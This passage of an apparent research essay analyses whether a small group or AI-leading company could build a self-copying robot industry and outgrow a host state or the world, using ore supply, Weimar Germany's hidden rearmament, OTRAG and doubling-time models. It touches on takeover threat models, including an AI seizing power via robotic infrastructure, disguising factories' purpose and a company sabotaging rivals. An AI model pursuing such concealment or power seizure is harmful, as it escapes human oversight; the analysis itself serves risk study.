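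Ordering ahead also requires an accurate forecast. If the owners expect their industry to double every year but each doubling takes two years, after three years they will have eight times their original supply of ore and need only 2.8 times. They will have no use for nearly two-thirds of the ore unless somebody else buys it. Indonesia's nickel producers already have a milder version of this problem. Karyza (2026), in *RI, Tsingshan discuss ‘deeper’ nickel downstream projects in Morowali, Weda Bay*, reports that companies at Morowali, including Tsingshan, are preparing to cut output together because prices have fallen and costs have risen.

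A government planning for a whole country could accept that risk and pay for the mines with taxes. A newcomer would have to persuade a mining company or a bank that it would need eight times as much metal in three years, when its only evidence might be one small factory. Rio Tinto and BHP had spent $2 billion on Resolution by 2021 and still want more studies before they commit to building it, even though copper already has plenty of buyers. The newcomer could pay in advance instead, but that would leave it less money for its own growth.

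### Why poorer ore matters so little in the model

Even with enough mines, the quality of ore falls as companies use up the best deposits. Copper ore averaged about 2 per cent copper in 1900 and averages about 0.5 per cent today. Binder estimates that mines would have to use ore with 0.37 per cent copper if the economy doubled, and 0.25 per cent if it grew fivefold. Getting a tonne of copper from ore half as rich means digging and crushing twice as much rock, so in the fivefold case mines would need twice as much equipment per tonne.

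But poorer ores lower Binder's growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because metal mines hold a small share of the economy's equipment. That adds roughly a week to a doubling time of ten and a half months. Growth beyond tenfold could be harder. At ore grades around 0.1 per cent, copper is locked inside ordinary rock instead of forming separate grains, and extracting it might take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Binder expects industry to switch to aluminium for most wiring before then.

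This result applies to an economy that owns all its mines and gets metal at the cost of production. A small buyer pays the market price, which can rise far above that cost when everyone else is expanding. It may also depend on a single country for some metals, which can raise the price further. Europeans pay around five times as much as Chinese buyers for heavy rare earths, according to IEA figures quoted by Crux Investor. Binder's 0.02 is good evidence that geology won't stop a large economy from doubling, but not that a small group could get the metal it needs.

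### Buying metal and scrap

A small group does have the advantage of needing very little metal at first. The table assumes that its base starts at 10,000 tonnes, about the weight of the Eiffel Tower, and is 80 per cent steel and 4 per cent copper. It also assumes that the base doubles every year, that the group buys all its metal and that nothing wears out. Each year's purchases are compared with present world output of about 1.85 billion tonnes of steel and 23 million tonnes of mined copper.

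| Doubling | Steel bought, tonnes | Share of world output | Copper bought, tonnes | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8,000 | 0.0004% | 400 | 0.002% |
| 5th | 128,000 | 0.007% | 6,400 | 0.03% |
| 10th | 4.1 million | 0.2% | 205,000 | 0.9% |
| 11th | 8.2 million | 0.4% | 410,000 | 1.8% |
| 13th | 33 million | 1.8% | 1.6 million | 7% |
| 15th | 131 million | 7% | 6.6 million | 28% |
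| 17th | 524 million | 28% | 26 million | 114% |

If 1 per cent of world output counts as a visible share, the group's demand for copper would reach it at the 11th doubling and its demand for steel at the 13th. Nickel would also reach it at the 11th if it made up half a per cent of the base. Below that share, the group could probably buy what it needed without moving world prices much. At the early 2026 price of about $13,000 a tonne, copper would cost $5 million for the first doubling and about $2.7 billion for the tenth.

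National markets are much smaller. Resolution's owners say its 450,000 tonnes a year would meet a quarter of American demand, which implies a total of about 1.8 million tonnes. A group that bought only in the United States would pass 1 per cent of that total at the seventh doubling.

Scrap would let the group avoid mines for a while, and an electric furnace can melt scrap steel without coal or ore. But the world recycles only about 600 million tonnes of steel a year, so a group that used only scrap would reach 1 per cent of the supply at the 11th doubling instead of the 13th. Scrap from cars and appliances also contains copper, which makes steel crack when mills roll it hot, so the group would have to sort it carefully or mix in new iron. Copper scrap is easier to reuse, and American companies are adding plants to process it. A scrap smelter in Georgia and a scrap refinery in Kentucky started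 up in 2025, according to the US Geological Survey's *Copper* (2026).

The group could therefore go about ten doublings without owning a mine, but it would have to decide to build one earlier. If getting permission and building the mine took four years, the group would have to apply during the seventh doubling to have copper from it by the 11th. It would be asking a government to approve a mine nearly as large as Resolution while buying only a sixteenth as much copper as that mine would produce.

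## Hidden rearmament in Weimar Germany and the rocket firm OTRAG

A group that applies to build mines, pipelines and power lines can't hide its factories, but it might disguise their purpose or build them in a country that doesn't object. The German army tried both in the 1920s, after the Treaty of Versailles had banned it from having aircraft, tanks and submarines, and kept its programme going for more than a decade. In the 1970s a private West German company, OTRAG, openly tested rockets in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which it said were for launching satellites. It had to leave Zaire less than two years after its first launch.

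### Telling an airliner from a warplane

Allied inspectors enforcing the treaty in Germany had to decide which aircraft it covered. One hard case was the F-13, an all-metal airliner that the engineer Hugo Junkers built at Dessau. Byers recounts in *Power and Initiative in Twentieth Century Germany* (2002) that the inspectors classed it as civilian in May 1920. In June, after German firms had repeatedly broken the rules, the Allies extended the ban to all German aircraft. In October the inspectors confiscated eleven F-13s that Junkers had packed for shipment to the United States.

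The aircraft had not changed in those five months, but the Allies had become more suspicious of Germany, and they had their own manufacturers to protect. A French report called the F-13 "the craft of the future", and the inspectors had offered to let Junkers export twenty if he gave one free to each of five Allied countries.

In 1922 the Allies let Germany make civil aircraft again, but classed any that exceeded set limits on speed, engine size, ceiling and weight as military. Germany responded by applying the same limits to foreign airliners that landed there and threatening to confiscate any that exceeded them. The limits kept German aircraft slow, but could not be used to tell what anyone intended to do with the aircraft.

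Civil aviation helped the army mostly by keeping skilled people employed. Junkers hired a group of wartime pilots to run his airline, including Erhard Milch, who later became a field marshal in Hitler's air force. The official in charge of civil aviation from late 1920, a former bomber pilot, owed his job to the army's commander, Hans von Seeckt.

### The factory at Fili

The German army wanted to make warplanes in a country beyond the inspectors' reach. Soviet Russia wanted an aircraft industry and shared the army's hostility to Poland. In 1921 Seeckt's staff set up a secret office to deal with the Soviet government, and in November 1922 Junkers agreed to run a factory at Fili, just outside Moscow. The contract required a capacity of 300 aircraft and 450 engines a year by March 1924.

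The factory never came close to this. The Soviet government ordered 100 aircraft in December 1922, but two years later it had received only 73, and none performed as well as promised. Fili had no railway connection and needed extensive repairs, so Junkers made the aircraft at Dessau and shipped them to Russia for assembly. This brought some of the forbidden work back to Germany and left Fili dependent on German suppliers. When French troops occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, they cut off the company that made Junkers's aluminium alloy, and work stopped at both plants.

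Money was just as short. The army had promised 140 million paper marks, but inflation soon destroyed their value, and the first 40 million were worth about $118,000. By April 1924 Junkers's company said it had spent $1.5 million on Fili, more than the combined contributions of the German and Soviet governments.

The Soviet government had guaranteed to buy only a fifth of the planned output. Byers argues that once Junkers had equipped the factory and trained Soviet designers, the government had little further use for him, so it withheld large orders and waited for him to default. It bought the factory in December 1926 for six million marks. By 1941 the factory employed more than 12,000 people.

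### Lipetsk and what the Allies knew

The army did better with a flying school at Lipetsk, about 500 kilometres south-east of Moscow, where it leased an airfield in 1925. Nearly 1,000 Germans lived there over the years, according to *Sowing the Wind*, by the historian Ian Johnson in War on the Rocks. Most of Germany's aircraft makers sent prototypes there to be tested. The school needed only an airfield and a few dozen aircraft, and the army bought its first fighters from the Dutch company Fokker.

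The Allies learned about the Russian projects early. A French report from 1923, quoted on the website Aviation of World War II, named the Junkers company as the main supplier to the Soviet air force. Its owner, Hugo Junkers, threatened to go to the press that year when the army bought fighters from Fokker instead of from him. In 1926, after heavy losses, he passed details to members of the German parliament. The Manchester Guardian published the story that December, and the German government fell.

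In January 1927 the Allied inspectors wrote in their final report that Germany "has never disarmed, has never had the intention of disarming". But the school at Lipetsk grew after the scandal. War on the Rocks attributes this to a lack of political will: American officials were indifferent, British leaders tended to sympathise with Germany, and France was too weak to act alone. The school closed in 1933, when Hitler no longer saw a need to hide rearmament.

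The German navy's secret projects followed a similar course. According to the CIA's *The Lohmann Affair*, Captain Walther Lohmann controlled secret funds of about $30 million. He spent some of it on a submarine design office in the Netherlands and on "commercial" aircraft that closely resembled foreign warplanes. He also invested in a film company and a scheme to sell bacon to the British. In August 1927 a financial journalist exposed the payments to the film company, with help from a former director who had resigned in disgust. The cabinet pressured the journalist's newspaper, retired Lohmann and appointed a commission to supervise secret projects. Illegal spending then rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933. *The Lohmann Affair* concludes that London and Paris probably chose to ignore the affair.

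Both leaks came from businessmen with a grievance. A private group would probably face the same risk, since it would also depend on suppliers and investors who could lose money. But it would have no cabinet to quiet the newspapers, and no army or navy to continue the work if its front companies went bankrupt.

### What Germany built after 1933

The secret programme was tiny compared with what followed. The table's production figures come from a British official history, as reproduced in ibiblio's *Development of German Air Power, 1933–34*. Its employment figures come from the website Weapons and Warfare and are less reliable.

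| Year | Aircraft built | Combat aircraft among them | Workers in the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1933 | 368 | 0 | 4,000 in January |
| 1934 | 1,968 | 840 | 16,870 at the start of the year |
| 1935 | 3,183 | 1,823 | 59,600 in April |
| 1936 | 5,112 | 2,530 | 110,600 in April |

In an average week of 1936, German factories built as many aircraft as Fili had delivered in two years. Output doubled about every nine and a half months between 1933 and 1936, faster than Binder's 14 months for a whole economy. But the workforce grew even faster than output, so the industry expanded by drawing people and materials from the rest of Germany. Germany did not admit to having an air force until March 1935. By then the industry employed tens of thousands of people, far too many to keep the expansion secret.

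Johnson gives the secret years more credit, arguing in the University of Notre Dame's *Historian offers first deep dive into secret German-Soviet alliance that laid groundwork* that Germany could rearm in six years only because of its earlier partnership with the Soviet Union. He is probably right that the factories would have started later without tested designs and trained airmen. The CIA's *Long Term Deception* makes the related point that a British analyst judging German air power in 1938 would have been unwise to ignore evidence from before Hitler took office.

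Designs and training are much easier to hide than mass production, though. A group today could develop robots and their software in a single building, but it could not make millions of robots there. Germany also had a large civilian industry to convert once it began to rearm openly, while a small group would have to build one first.

The German state kept control of the companies it had used. It forced Hugo Junkers out of his firm, and in 1934 the police put him under house arrest. By 1938 the state-owned Junkers works employed more than 45,000 people making aircraft for Hitler's air force.

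### OTRAG in Zaire and Libya

The engineer Lutz Kayser founded OTRAG in 1974 with money from about 600 private investors. He planned to mass-produce one simple rocket module, a tube 27 centimetres wide with its own engine, and to bundle as many as each launch required. His largest design used 625 modules to lift ten tonnes into orbit. Kayser expected this to cost about a tenth as much as an ordinary rocket.

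OTRAG needed somewhere to test its rockets, and around 1976 it leased a range in Zaire larger than Portugal. Kayser's two most famous advisers were Kurt Debus, who had run NASA's Kennedy Space Center, and the rocket designer Wernher von Braun. Both had warned him against the lease because they feared that Zaire would acquire missile technology.

OTRAG launched its first rocket in May 1977 and its second a year later. Both were small test vehicles made of four modules, and they reached about 15 and 30 kilometres. The third crashed within seconds of launch on 5 June 1978, as Zaire's president, Mobutu Sese Seko, watched.

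By then several governments wanted OTRAG gone. According to The Week's *How a German firm and African dictator tried to launch satellites from* (2020), the failure gave American, Soviet and French officials another argument to use with Mobutu. He told the company it could stay but could not launch more rockets. Several of its staff died in a boat accident a few months later, and OTRAG left in April 1979.

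In another account of the decision, West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, promised Mobutu an extra 100 million marks in development aid. Both accounts could be true. Either way, foreign governments could offer Mobutu more, or threaten him with worse, than a rocket company could. If Schmidt did make the promise, OTRAG's own government helped pay for its removal, whereas Junkers had gone to Russia with the German army's encouragement.

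OTRAG moved to the Libyan desert in 1980 and launched 14 more test rockets there in 1981 and 1982. Its last rocket, launched from Sweden in 1983, reached only four kilometres. When the company shut down in 1987, Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, confiscated its equipment and the investors lost their money. OTRAG never assembled a rocket that could reach orbit.

### Hiding a factory and hiding its purpose

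OTRAG's test site was not secret. Reason's *African Deception* (1978) notes that American aerospace engineers had known about the company and its designs for several years. The writer had admired OTRAG but had come to suspect that it was a cover, and in 1974 had praised Howard Hughes's ocean-mining project, which turned out to be a CIA operation to recover a Soviet submarine.

In May 1978 NZPA-Reuter's *Attack ‘aims to end rocket tests’* repeated a London newspaper's claim that East Germany was directing an attack on Zaire, apparently to stop OTRAG's rocket tests. The claim had no named source and deserves little weight, but it gives an idea of the suspicion around the company. A rocket that can carry a satellite can also carry a warhead, and Kayser could not prove that nobody would ever use his rockets as missiles.

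Outsiders can find a factory from satellite images, electricity use and deliveries, as they did with xAI's data centres. To learn its purpose, they need to know about orders, plans and the intentions of the people in charge, all of which can change. The purpose of a base that copies itself is even harder to learn, because most of its output in the early years is more mines, mills and machine tools. Its owners could truthfully call it civilian for years and start making weapons later. Inspectors would learn more from its size, its growth rate and who could give it orders than from looking for weapons.

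*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that others would see a conventional robot industry and attack it before it was complete. An AI trying to seize power would therefore have to take over a country first, and the same reasoning applies to people. But others might see the industry and still not attack it, just as the Allies had good evidence of German rearmament in 1927 and did not stop it.

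Slow government reactions would matter more if a hidden robot industry were doubling. Lipetsk stayed open for more than six years after the Manchester Guardian's story. An industry that doubled every 14 months would grow more than 40-fold in that time. OTRAG left Zaire 23 months after its first launch, long enough for only about threefold growth. OTRAG seems the better guide to how governments would treat a private group, since no state was willing to defend it. Governments might also react faster to a robot industry than they did to Lipetsk, or start building robot industries of their own.

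### Civilian and military robots

A small camera drone and a small attack drone can use the same kinds of motor, battery and flight computer. The attack drone also needs a munition, a way to reach its target despite jamming, and a person or system to select that target. A drone factory could therefore switch to military airframes fairly quickly, but it would still need explosives and fuses, which come from a separate industry that governments license and monitor. An army also needs trained operators, spare parts and a way to coordinate thousands of drones.

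Ground robots need less conversion for some military jobs and far more for others. A robot that carries crates in a warehouse could carry ammunition in a depot with no changes. Fighting is much harder, because humanoids are still slow and need frequent charging even on a flat factory floor. A combat robot would also have to cope with mud, rain and broken radio links, and would probably have wheels or tracks instead of legs.

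Export rules are meant to identify restricted goods by performance, as the Allies' rules were in 1922. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 states, covers drones that can fly beyond the operator's sight for at least an hour, or for at least 30 minutes if they can handle gusts of about 46 kilometres an hour. Its entry for robots covers a few special types, such as those built to withstand high radiation or to work safely around explosives, and an ordinary factory humanoid is not built for either purpose.

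These rules apply to one machine at a time and were not designed for judging whether 100,000 ordinary carrying robots would give their owner a military advantage. Software also makes the line between civilian and military machines less stable. Turning an airliner into a bomber took workshops and new parts, which inspectors could look for, but a company can change what its robots do with a software update.

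Recent government measures mostly deal with foreign suppliers. In September 2025 the US Commerce Department began investigating whether imported robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. That December the US Federal Communications Commission stopped approving new models of foreign-made drones, though it exempted some in January 2026. In March 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from buying Chinese ground robots, including humanoids. China has banned exports of civilian drones for military use since 2024. In May 2026 it began requiring owners to register new drones under their real names before flying them.

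Such measures may reduce spying and dependence on a rival's factories. None of them limits how many robots a company can build at home or requires it to report how fast its capacity is growing. A government that wanted early warning of an industrial build-up would have to collect that information separately.

### What a host gains and what it can seize

A host has its own reasons for accepting a guest, and they may not last as long as the guest needs.

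| Guest and host | What the host wanted | How the arrangement ended | What the host kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junkers at Fili, Soviet Union, 1922–26 | An aircraft industry | The host withheld orders, then bought the works | The factory and trained designers |
| German army at Lipetsk, Soviet Union, 1925–33 | Training and new technology | Germany no longer needed secrecy | The airfield and copies of German designs |
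| OTRAG in Zaire, 1976–79 | Rent | The host banned launches under foreign pressure | An airstrip |
| OTRAG in Libya, 1980–87 | Rocket technology | The company shut down | Equipment it apparently couldn't use |

The Soviet Union, which Germany would invade in 1941, gained the most. Johnson, in *The Road to Worldwide Conflagration*, counts 255 agreements that the Red Army negotiated with German firms for factories, weapons and technical help. Soviet tank production rose from 26 in 1928 to 3,121 in 1932. By the eve of the Second World War, most Soviet tanks came from factories that German firms had built, managed or equipped.

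Libya had the equipment but apparently too few parts and too little knowledge to continue OTRAG's work. A government that seized a robot factory today might have the same trouble if the robots depended on AI in another country. If the AI ran in a local data centre, the government could seize the computers too, but it might still need the owners' staff or passwords to use them.

Special economic zones, where a state offers investors lower taxes or lighter rules, could shorten the permit delays that held up Tesla and xAI. But a zone's rules last only as long as the state accepts them. Próspera, a privately run zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, had its own regulations and a promise of long-term legal stability. Honduras repealed the law behind it in 2022, and in 2024 the country's supreme court ruled such zones unconstitutional. Próspera has kept operating while its owners seek almost $11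 billion in compensation from a tribunal, which can't give them control of the police or the ports.

A state-backed AI site offers a guest more electricity and a richer sponsor. In Abu Dhabi, the state-linked company G42 is building a campus for OpenAI and others with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about three times that of xAI's turbines at Southaven. The host gains an industry and influence over it. But the campus depends on American chips, which need export licences, so the US government can also limit its growth. Such a site is also exposed to attack by the host's enemies. In March 2026 Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates.

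Even a country with strong property rights may intervene. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in the Netherlands that makes simple chips for cars, because it feared losing the technology to China. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, which packages most of the chips, and carmakers in several countries ran short. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. Each government controlled only part of the company's production, so neither could run all of it alone. A group that spread its factories over several countries to avoid depending on one host would give each a way to stop production.

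A group whose factories kept doubling could outgrow its host country, a danger that Zaire and the Soviet Union never faced. Suppose the group starts with $1 billion worth of plant in a country that has $340 billion worth of buildings and equipment, 1 per cent of the American total. If the country's own stock did not grow, the group would overtake it after 8.4 doublings, or just under ten years at 14 months each. To protect itself, the host could take a share of the group's output and spend it on its own factories and army. A 30 per cent share would lengthen the group's doubling time from 14 months to 20. The host would have to insist on these terms early, while the group still needed its land, power and ports.

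## One company against the world economy

In an essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asks whether a company that outgrew its host country could also outgrow the rest of the world, producing more than half of global output. He imagines a company with a monopoly on the most advanced AI, $1 trillion of physical capital (factories, robots and other equipment) and nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. To pass that within nine months, the company would have to double its capital about once a month.

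### Nine doublings in nine months

The company in Davidson's scenario first has to get its monopoly. It might be the first to automate AI research, then stay ahead by buying up most of the world's AI chips, lobbying for favourable rules or sabotaging its rivals. Davidson expects AI eventually to do far more thinking than people, so the company would control nearly all the world's cognitive labour. It would still lack machines and buildings, which belong to millions of other owners. Buying them would take 400 years even at $1 trillion a year, which is more than the US government spends on physical capital.

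Capital that copied itself could exceed the rest of the world's capital much sooner, since nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion. Davidson roughly estimates the rest of the world's capital at $400 trillion. He multiplies world output, about $100 trillion a year, by four, a typical ratio of capital to output. Even if only a quarter of that capital were useful to industry, the company would still need seven doublings.

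Davidson concluded that this was plausible but unlikely. He expected physical capital to double in about a year once companies had artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the cognitive work people do. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.7 trillion in nine months. Binder's central estimate in *The AI industrial explosion part 3* is a doubling every four to eight months. Over the same period, that would turn $1 trillion into between $2 trillion and $5 trillion, or roughly 1 per cent of the world's capital.

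He later decided that he had set the company's deadline too early. He had assumed that the company must win before anyone else has AGI, because the rest of the world, with far more factories, would then make more machines in its next doubling than the company had ever made, and would learn more from making them. A reader's question led him to think that smarter AI could learn more from each machine, so the company's advantage might last through a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI improves its own software faster and faster until the gains run out. By the end of it, the company would have much better AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots.

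This made Davidson raise his estimate of the company's chances, though he would still bet against it. The revised version also depends on the software explosion happening. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought estimates about a 50 per cent chance that software improvements alone could keep accelerating.

### How long each seed would take

The table shows how many years seeds of different sizes would need to reach $1 trillion and then $400 trillion at a constant doubling time.

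| Seed | $1 trillion, doubling every 12 months | Every 3 months | Every month | $400 trillion, doubling every 12 months | Every 3 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 10.0 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 18.6 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| $10 billion | 6.6 | 1.7 | 0.6 | 15.3 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| $100 billion | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| $1 trillion | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.6 | 2.2 | 0.7 |

A $1 billion seed that doubles every three months would pass the world's capital in about half the time a $1 trillion seed would take if it doubled once a year. Robot production is now growing more slowly than any rate in the table. Denain and Rivière found that it has been doubling about every three years on average, and at that pace the $1 billion seed would need 56 years.

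These times would be shorter if growth sped up along the way. If a base that first doubled in a year became twice as fast after every three doublings, nine doublings would take

3 × 1 + 3 × ½ + 3 × ¼ = 5.25 years

instead of nine. If the speedups never stopped, the size of the seed would hardly matter. A $1 billion seed would pass $400 trillion after 5.9 years, only nine months behind a $1 trillion seed. But by then it would be doubling in less than six days, and Binder's fastest solar supply takes 16. If doublings never took less than four months, about the limit Binder expects for known methods, the smaller seed would need 8.7 years and the larger one 5.4.

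The same problem affects the version that Davidson now finds most plausible, in which the company has a lead of about six months, capital worth about $250 billion and a doubling time that starts at a month and keeps falling. It needs 10.6 doublings to reach $400 trillion. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the company would get there in five and a half months, but by the end it would be doubling in under four days, which is presumably too fast for any industry made of steel and concrete.

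It is also unclear why a small base would speed up so quickly. Manufacturers usually improve as they make more of something, and a $1 billion base has built only $7 billion of new capital after three doublings. If the world invests a quarter of its output, it builds that much in about two and a half hours. The small base would have so little experience of its own that nearly all its improvement would have to come from better thinking and well-chosen experiments.

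### Matching one state's weapons

A group that wanted to defeat or deter one state would not need to outgrow the world economy. An economy between Italy's and France's in size would have roughly $10 trillion of capital, a fortieth of the world's total. Countries spend on average about 2.5 per cent of their output on their armed forces, and only part of that on weapons. If arms factories made up 1 per cent of the state's capital, they would be worth $100 billion.

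That is 1/4,000 of the world's capital, a difference of 12 doublings. A group with a $10 billion seed would match those factories after 3.3 doublings, which would take about four years at Binder's figure of 14 months per doubling. With a $1 billion seed, it would need nearly eight years.

To do this, the group would have to put all its capital into weapons, which would stop its growth. If it put in only a tenth, it would need another 3.3 doublings. Its arms factories would also need a supply of steel, chips and explosives. The state already has stocks of weapons and people trained to use them, and in a war it could convert its car plants to arms production, as the United States did in the 1940s. So $100 billion is a low estimate of what the group would need, although a group that made only cheap drones could get more firepower for its money.

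Technology could matter more than quantity. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast interview, suggests that growing to twice a rival's output could mean a 30-year technological lead, enough for military dominance. The reasoning is presumably that output has doubled about every 30 years in recent history, mostly because technology improved. This doesn't apply to an economy that doubles by copying its existing factories, because it would produce twice as many weapons but no more advanced ones.

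Having more weapons helps even less against a nuclear state. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a decisive advantage over other powers may require a lead large enough to undermine their nuclear deterrents. A company could make ten times as many drones as a nuclear state and still be unable to stop the state's missiles.

### What outside money can do

A group could also keep adding money from outside while its base grew. Binder works out the effect in *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, using a simple model in which investors pay for robot-run factories that start from nothing. The factories reinvest all their output and grow at a rate g. Each year investors also put in a share f of the existing economy's output, Y. The factories' capital, K, therefore grows by

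dK/dt = gK + fY

The first term is what the factories build for themselves and the second is what investors add. If Y stays constant, the solution is

K(t) = (fY/g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

The economy's total output has doubled when the factories produce as much as everyone else. If a dollar of yearly output takes v dollars of capital, that happens when K reaches vY, after

t = ln(1 + gv/f) ÷ g

Binder considers 13 per cent of output about the most that investors could provide, because that is what Americans now spend on buildings, equipment and housing. The rest of the economy mostly makes things robot factories can't use. Investing 13 per cent doubles output in about five years, and investing only 0.1 per cent still doubles it in about twelve. With g at 0.6 a year and v at 3, for example, the formula gives 4.5 and 12.5 years.

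Cutting the funding to a 130th causes a delay of only about eight years, or seven doublings. This is because the factories' growth rate at any moment is g + fY/K. At first K is small and outside money accounts for most of the growth. As K rises, fY/K shrinks towards zero and the growth rate settles at g, however much investors contribute.

In the long run, investing a constant fY per year has the same effect as a single payment of fY/g at the start, because money invested later has less time to multiply. If g is 0.6, investing $100 billion every year is eventually equivalent to investing $167 billion at once. Over 13 years, the first investor would spend $1.3 trillion and end up no further ahead than the second.

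A government that wanted to slow a group down by cutting off its investors would therefore have to act early. An industrial base that receives $100 billion a year gets a seventh of its growth from outside once it is worth $1 trillion, and less than a fiftieth once it is worth $10 trillion. Cutting off its chips or machine tools would do more damage, which the model leaves out because it assumes the factories can make everything they need.

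### Who could pay for the seed

Who could afford a seed in the table depends on its size. Roughly 3,000 people have fortunes of $1 billion or more, but most of that wealth is in company shares, and few of them could spend $1 billion on factories without selling shares or borrowing. Some large companies could pay for a $10 billion seed out of a year or two of profits.

A seed of $100 billion is about what one of the largest technology companies invests in a year. According to *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), the five largest in the United States spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, an average of $76 billion each, and are forecast to spend about twice as much in 2026. At that rate, an average one of them could buy the seed with about eight months of spending. But these companies have already committed so much to AI that they risk bankruptcy unless their profits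 grow to match. Executives who diverted the money into steel mills and machine tools would have to justify it to their boards and shareholders.

All five together would take more than a year to spend $1 trillion. Apart from them, only the largest states could pay for a seed of that size. Davidson came to think a company was unlikely to spend that much before its software stopped improving quickly.

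The group might instead earn the money as it grew. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour, and pays for itself in six weeks. If the group rented out such robots and spent all the income on more of them, the number it could afford would double about every four weeks. Factory capacity would then limit its growth long before money did. But the example leaves out the costs of computing, electricity and repairs, and rents would fall as robots became common. The group would also have to hand its robots to customers, who could take them apart.

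One commenter on Davidson's essay imagined a company with a monopoly on advanced AI earning money from software, drugs and consulting, and using the income to buy raw materials and hire workers until its own robot economy could take over. Davidson replied that established companies might demand a large share of the gains. His example was the lithography company ASML, which could refuse a poor offer and wait if a rival AI company were six months behind. The leading AI company could try to buy from ASML's suppliers and build the machines itself, but Davidson thought this would delay it by many months. If the AI company had to give up half of what it would otherwise reinvest, its doubling time would double.

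### The head start a group would need

Other owners of factories would not stand still while the group grew. Suppose a state starts to expand in the same way after a delay and then doubles just as fast as the group. From then on, the ratio between them stays the same, so the group must have drawn level before the state begins. With a doubling time of T, the head start it needs is

head start = T × log₂(state's base ÷ seed)

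The table shows the number of doublings this takes. The small country's $340 billion of buildings and equipment comes from the earlier example of a host, and the American figure of $34 trillion comes from Binder.

| Seed | Small country | United States | Whole world |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 8.4 | 15.1 | 18.6 |
| $10 billion | 5.1 | 11.7 | 15.3 |
| $100 billion | 1.8 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| $1 trillion | None | 5.1 | 8.6 |

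If factories doubled every 14 months, a company with $100 billion would need a head start of almost ten years on the United States. If they doubled every month, it would need eight and a half months. A lead in AI of less than a year can therefore be enough only if factories double in weeks.

A much shorter lead is enough to matter between rivals that start out equal. Binder points out that if output doubled every year, a state with a two-year head start would have four times its rival's production. The same two years would only raise the capital of the company with $100 billion from 1/340 of the American total to 1/85.

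The formula understates the group's prospects in one respect, because a state can't expand at full speed immediately. In *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*, the first two doublings of American energy output take a total of 6.6 years, with construction lags included and half of output reinvested. In that time, a company that bought the right mix of equipment and doubled every 14 months would double 5.7 times, gaining 3.7 doublings on the United States even if both started on the same day.

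That is not enough for most seeds. The company with $100 billion would still need a head start of five and a half years. With $1 trillion it would need about 20 months, which is conceivable if the government were slow to respond. Binder finds that the government could not speed up the change by reinvesting more than about 70 per cent of output, because the industries that make machines can expand only so fast. Even so, if plants run as in a wartime emergency, the country in his model has about 20 million robots after four years and hundreds of millions after eight.

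Rules and habits could slow the state further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a long-running disagreement about how quickly AGI would spread through the economy and finds the current evidence mixed. People who expect a slow spread point to regulatory approval, legal liability, reorganisation and organised opposition. Most of these would also delay a private company, but a government can change the rules.

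### Whether others could copy the leader

The formula assumes that the group and the state double equally fast. But if growth keeps accelerating, whoever is ahead grows faster. Davidson's main argument in the Forethought essay, which is about countries, depends on this. Suppose two countries follow the same accelerating path and the leader's output is 50 per cent larger. At today's growth of 3 per cent a year, the leader is 14 years ahead. If output later doubles every two years, a 14-year lead equals seven doublings, so the leader produces 128 times as much as the other country.

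Trade complicates this, because if the leader has a quarter of the world economy and the other countries trade with one another, they act as one economy three times its size and grow faster. Davidson therefore thinks a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. He considers this possible for the United States. Britain's output grew about eightfold relative to the world during the industrial revolution, and a similar gain would take the American share from 25 per cent to about 70. The leader would also have to do without foreign suppliers. In his example, suddenly ending trade cuts everyone's output to a third, which a country might accept for a short time if it expected to dominate afterwards.

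The same argument mostly counts against a company with 1/400 of the world's capital, because everyone else would be the larger trading bloc. The company could grow faster than the rest of the world only by keeping better technology to itself.

Davidson thinks copying is the strongest objection, even for a country. Japan and China grew quickly in the 20th century partly because they could adopt technology developed elsewhere. When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1, the announcement alone made similar models much easier to build. Robots would be hard to keep secret once anyone could buy one and dismantle it. He also expects American AI companies to compete for foreign customers, for instance by selling advice to German factories, where German workers would then build the new robots. A single company could refuse such deals more easily than a country could, so he thinks copying would be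 less of a problem for it. But the company would lose the income from those deals.

The commenter who imagined the company selling drugs and software thought rivals would copy its technology too slowly to matter, because people leak secrets and take products apart at human speed. If the leader's industry progressed 100 times faster than normal, engineers elsewhere would still need months to understand a new robot, and by then it would be obsolete. Spies would also learn little once AI systems did all the secret research and no human employee knew the results. Davidson asked why followers would not use AI to copy just as fast. The commenter answered that during such rapid progress, AI even six months behind would be far less capable, and Davidson agreed this was plausible.

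He added that followers would get equally good AI once the software improvements ran out, and would have time to catch up if industry still had years of growth ahead. This seems right at the speeds Binder's industrial statistics support. If factories double in a year, a company six months ahead gains only half a doubling before its rivals have the same AI, and they can then take months to copy a robot without falling far behind. The commenter's argument works only if factories double in a few weeks.

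A leader's position also depends on how quickly a follower can catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models competition between AI developers, distinguishes how long ago the leader was where the follower is now from how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. A follower six months behind may need much less than six months to catch up, because it can copy some of what the leader had to discover.

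### RAND's model of a leader and a follower

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed attempt to settle whether an early lead grows or shrinks. Sytsma models two blocs, a leader and a follower, and assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that nobody loses control of it. He tracks the leader's advantage in the quality of its technology, how widely it uses AI, and its computing hardware. He gives the leader a boost in all three that lasts between three months and two years and then fades.

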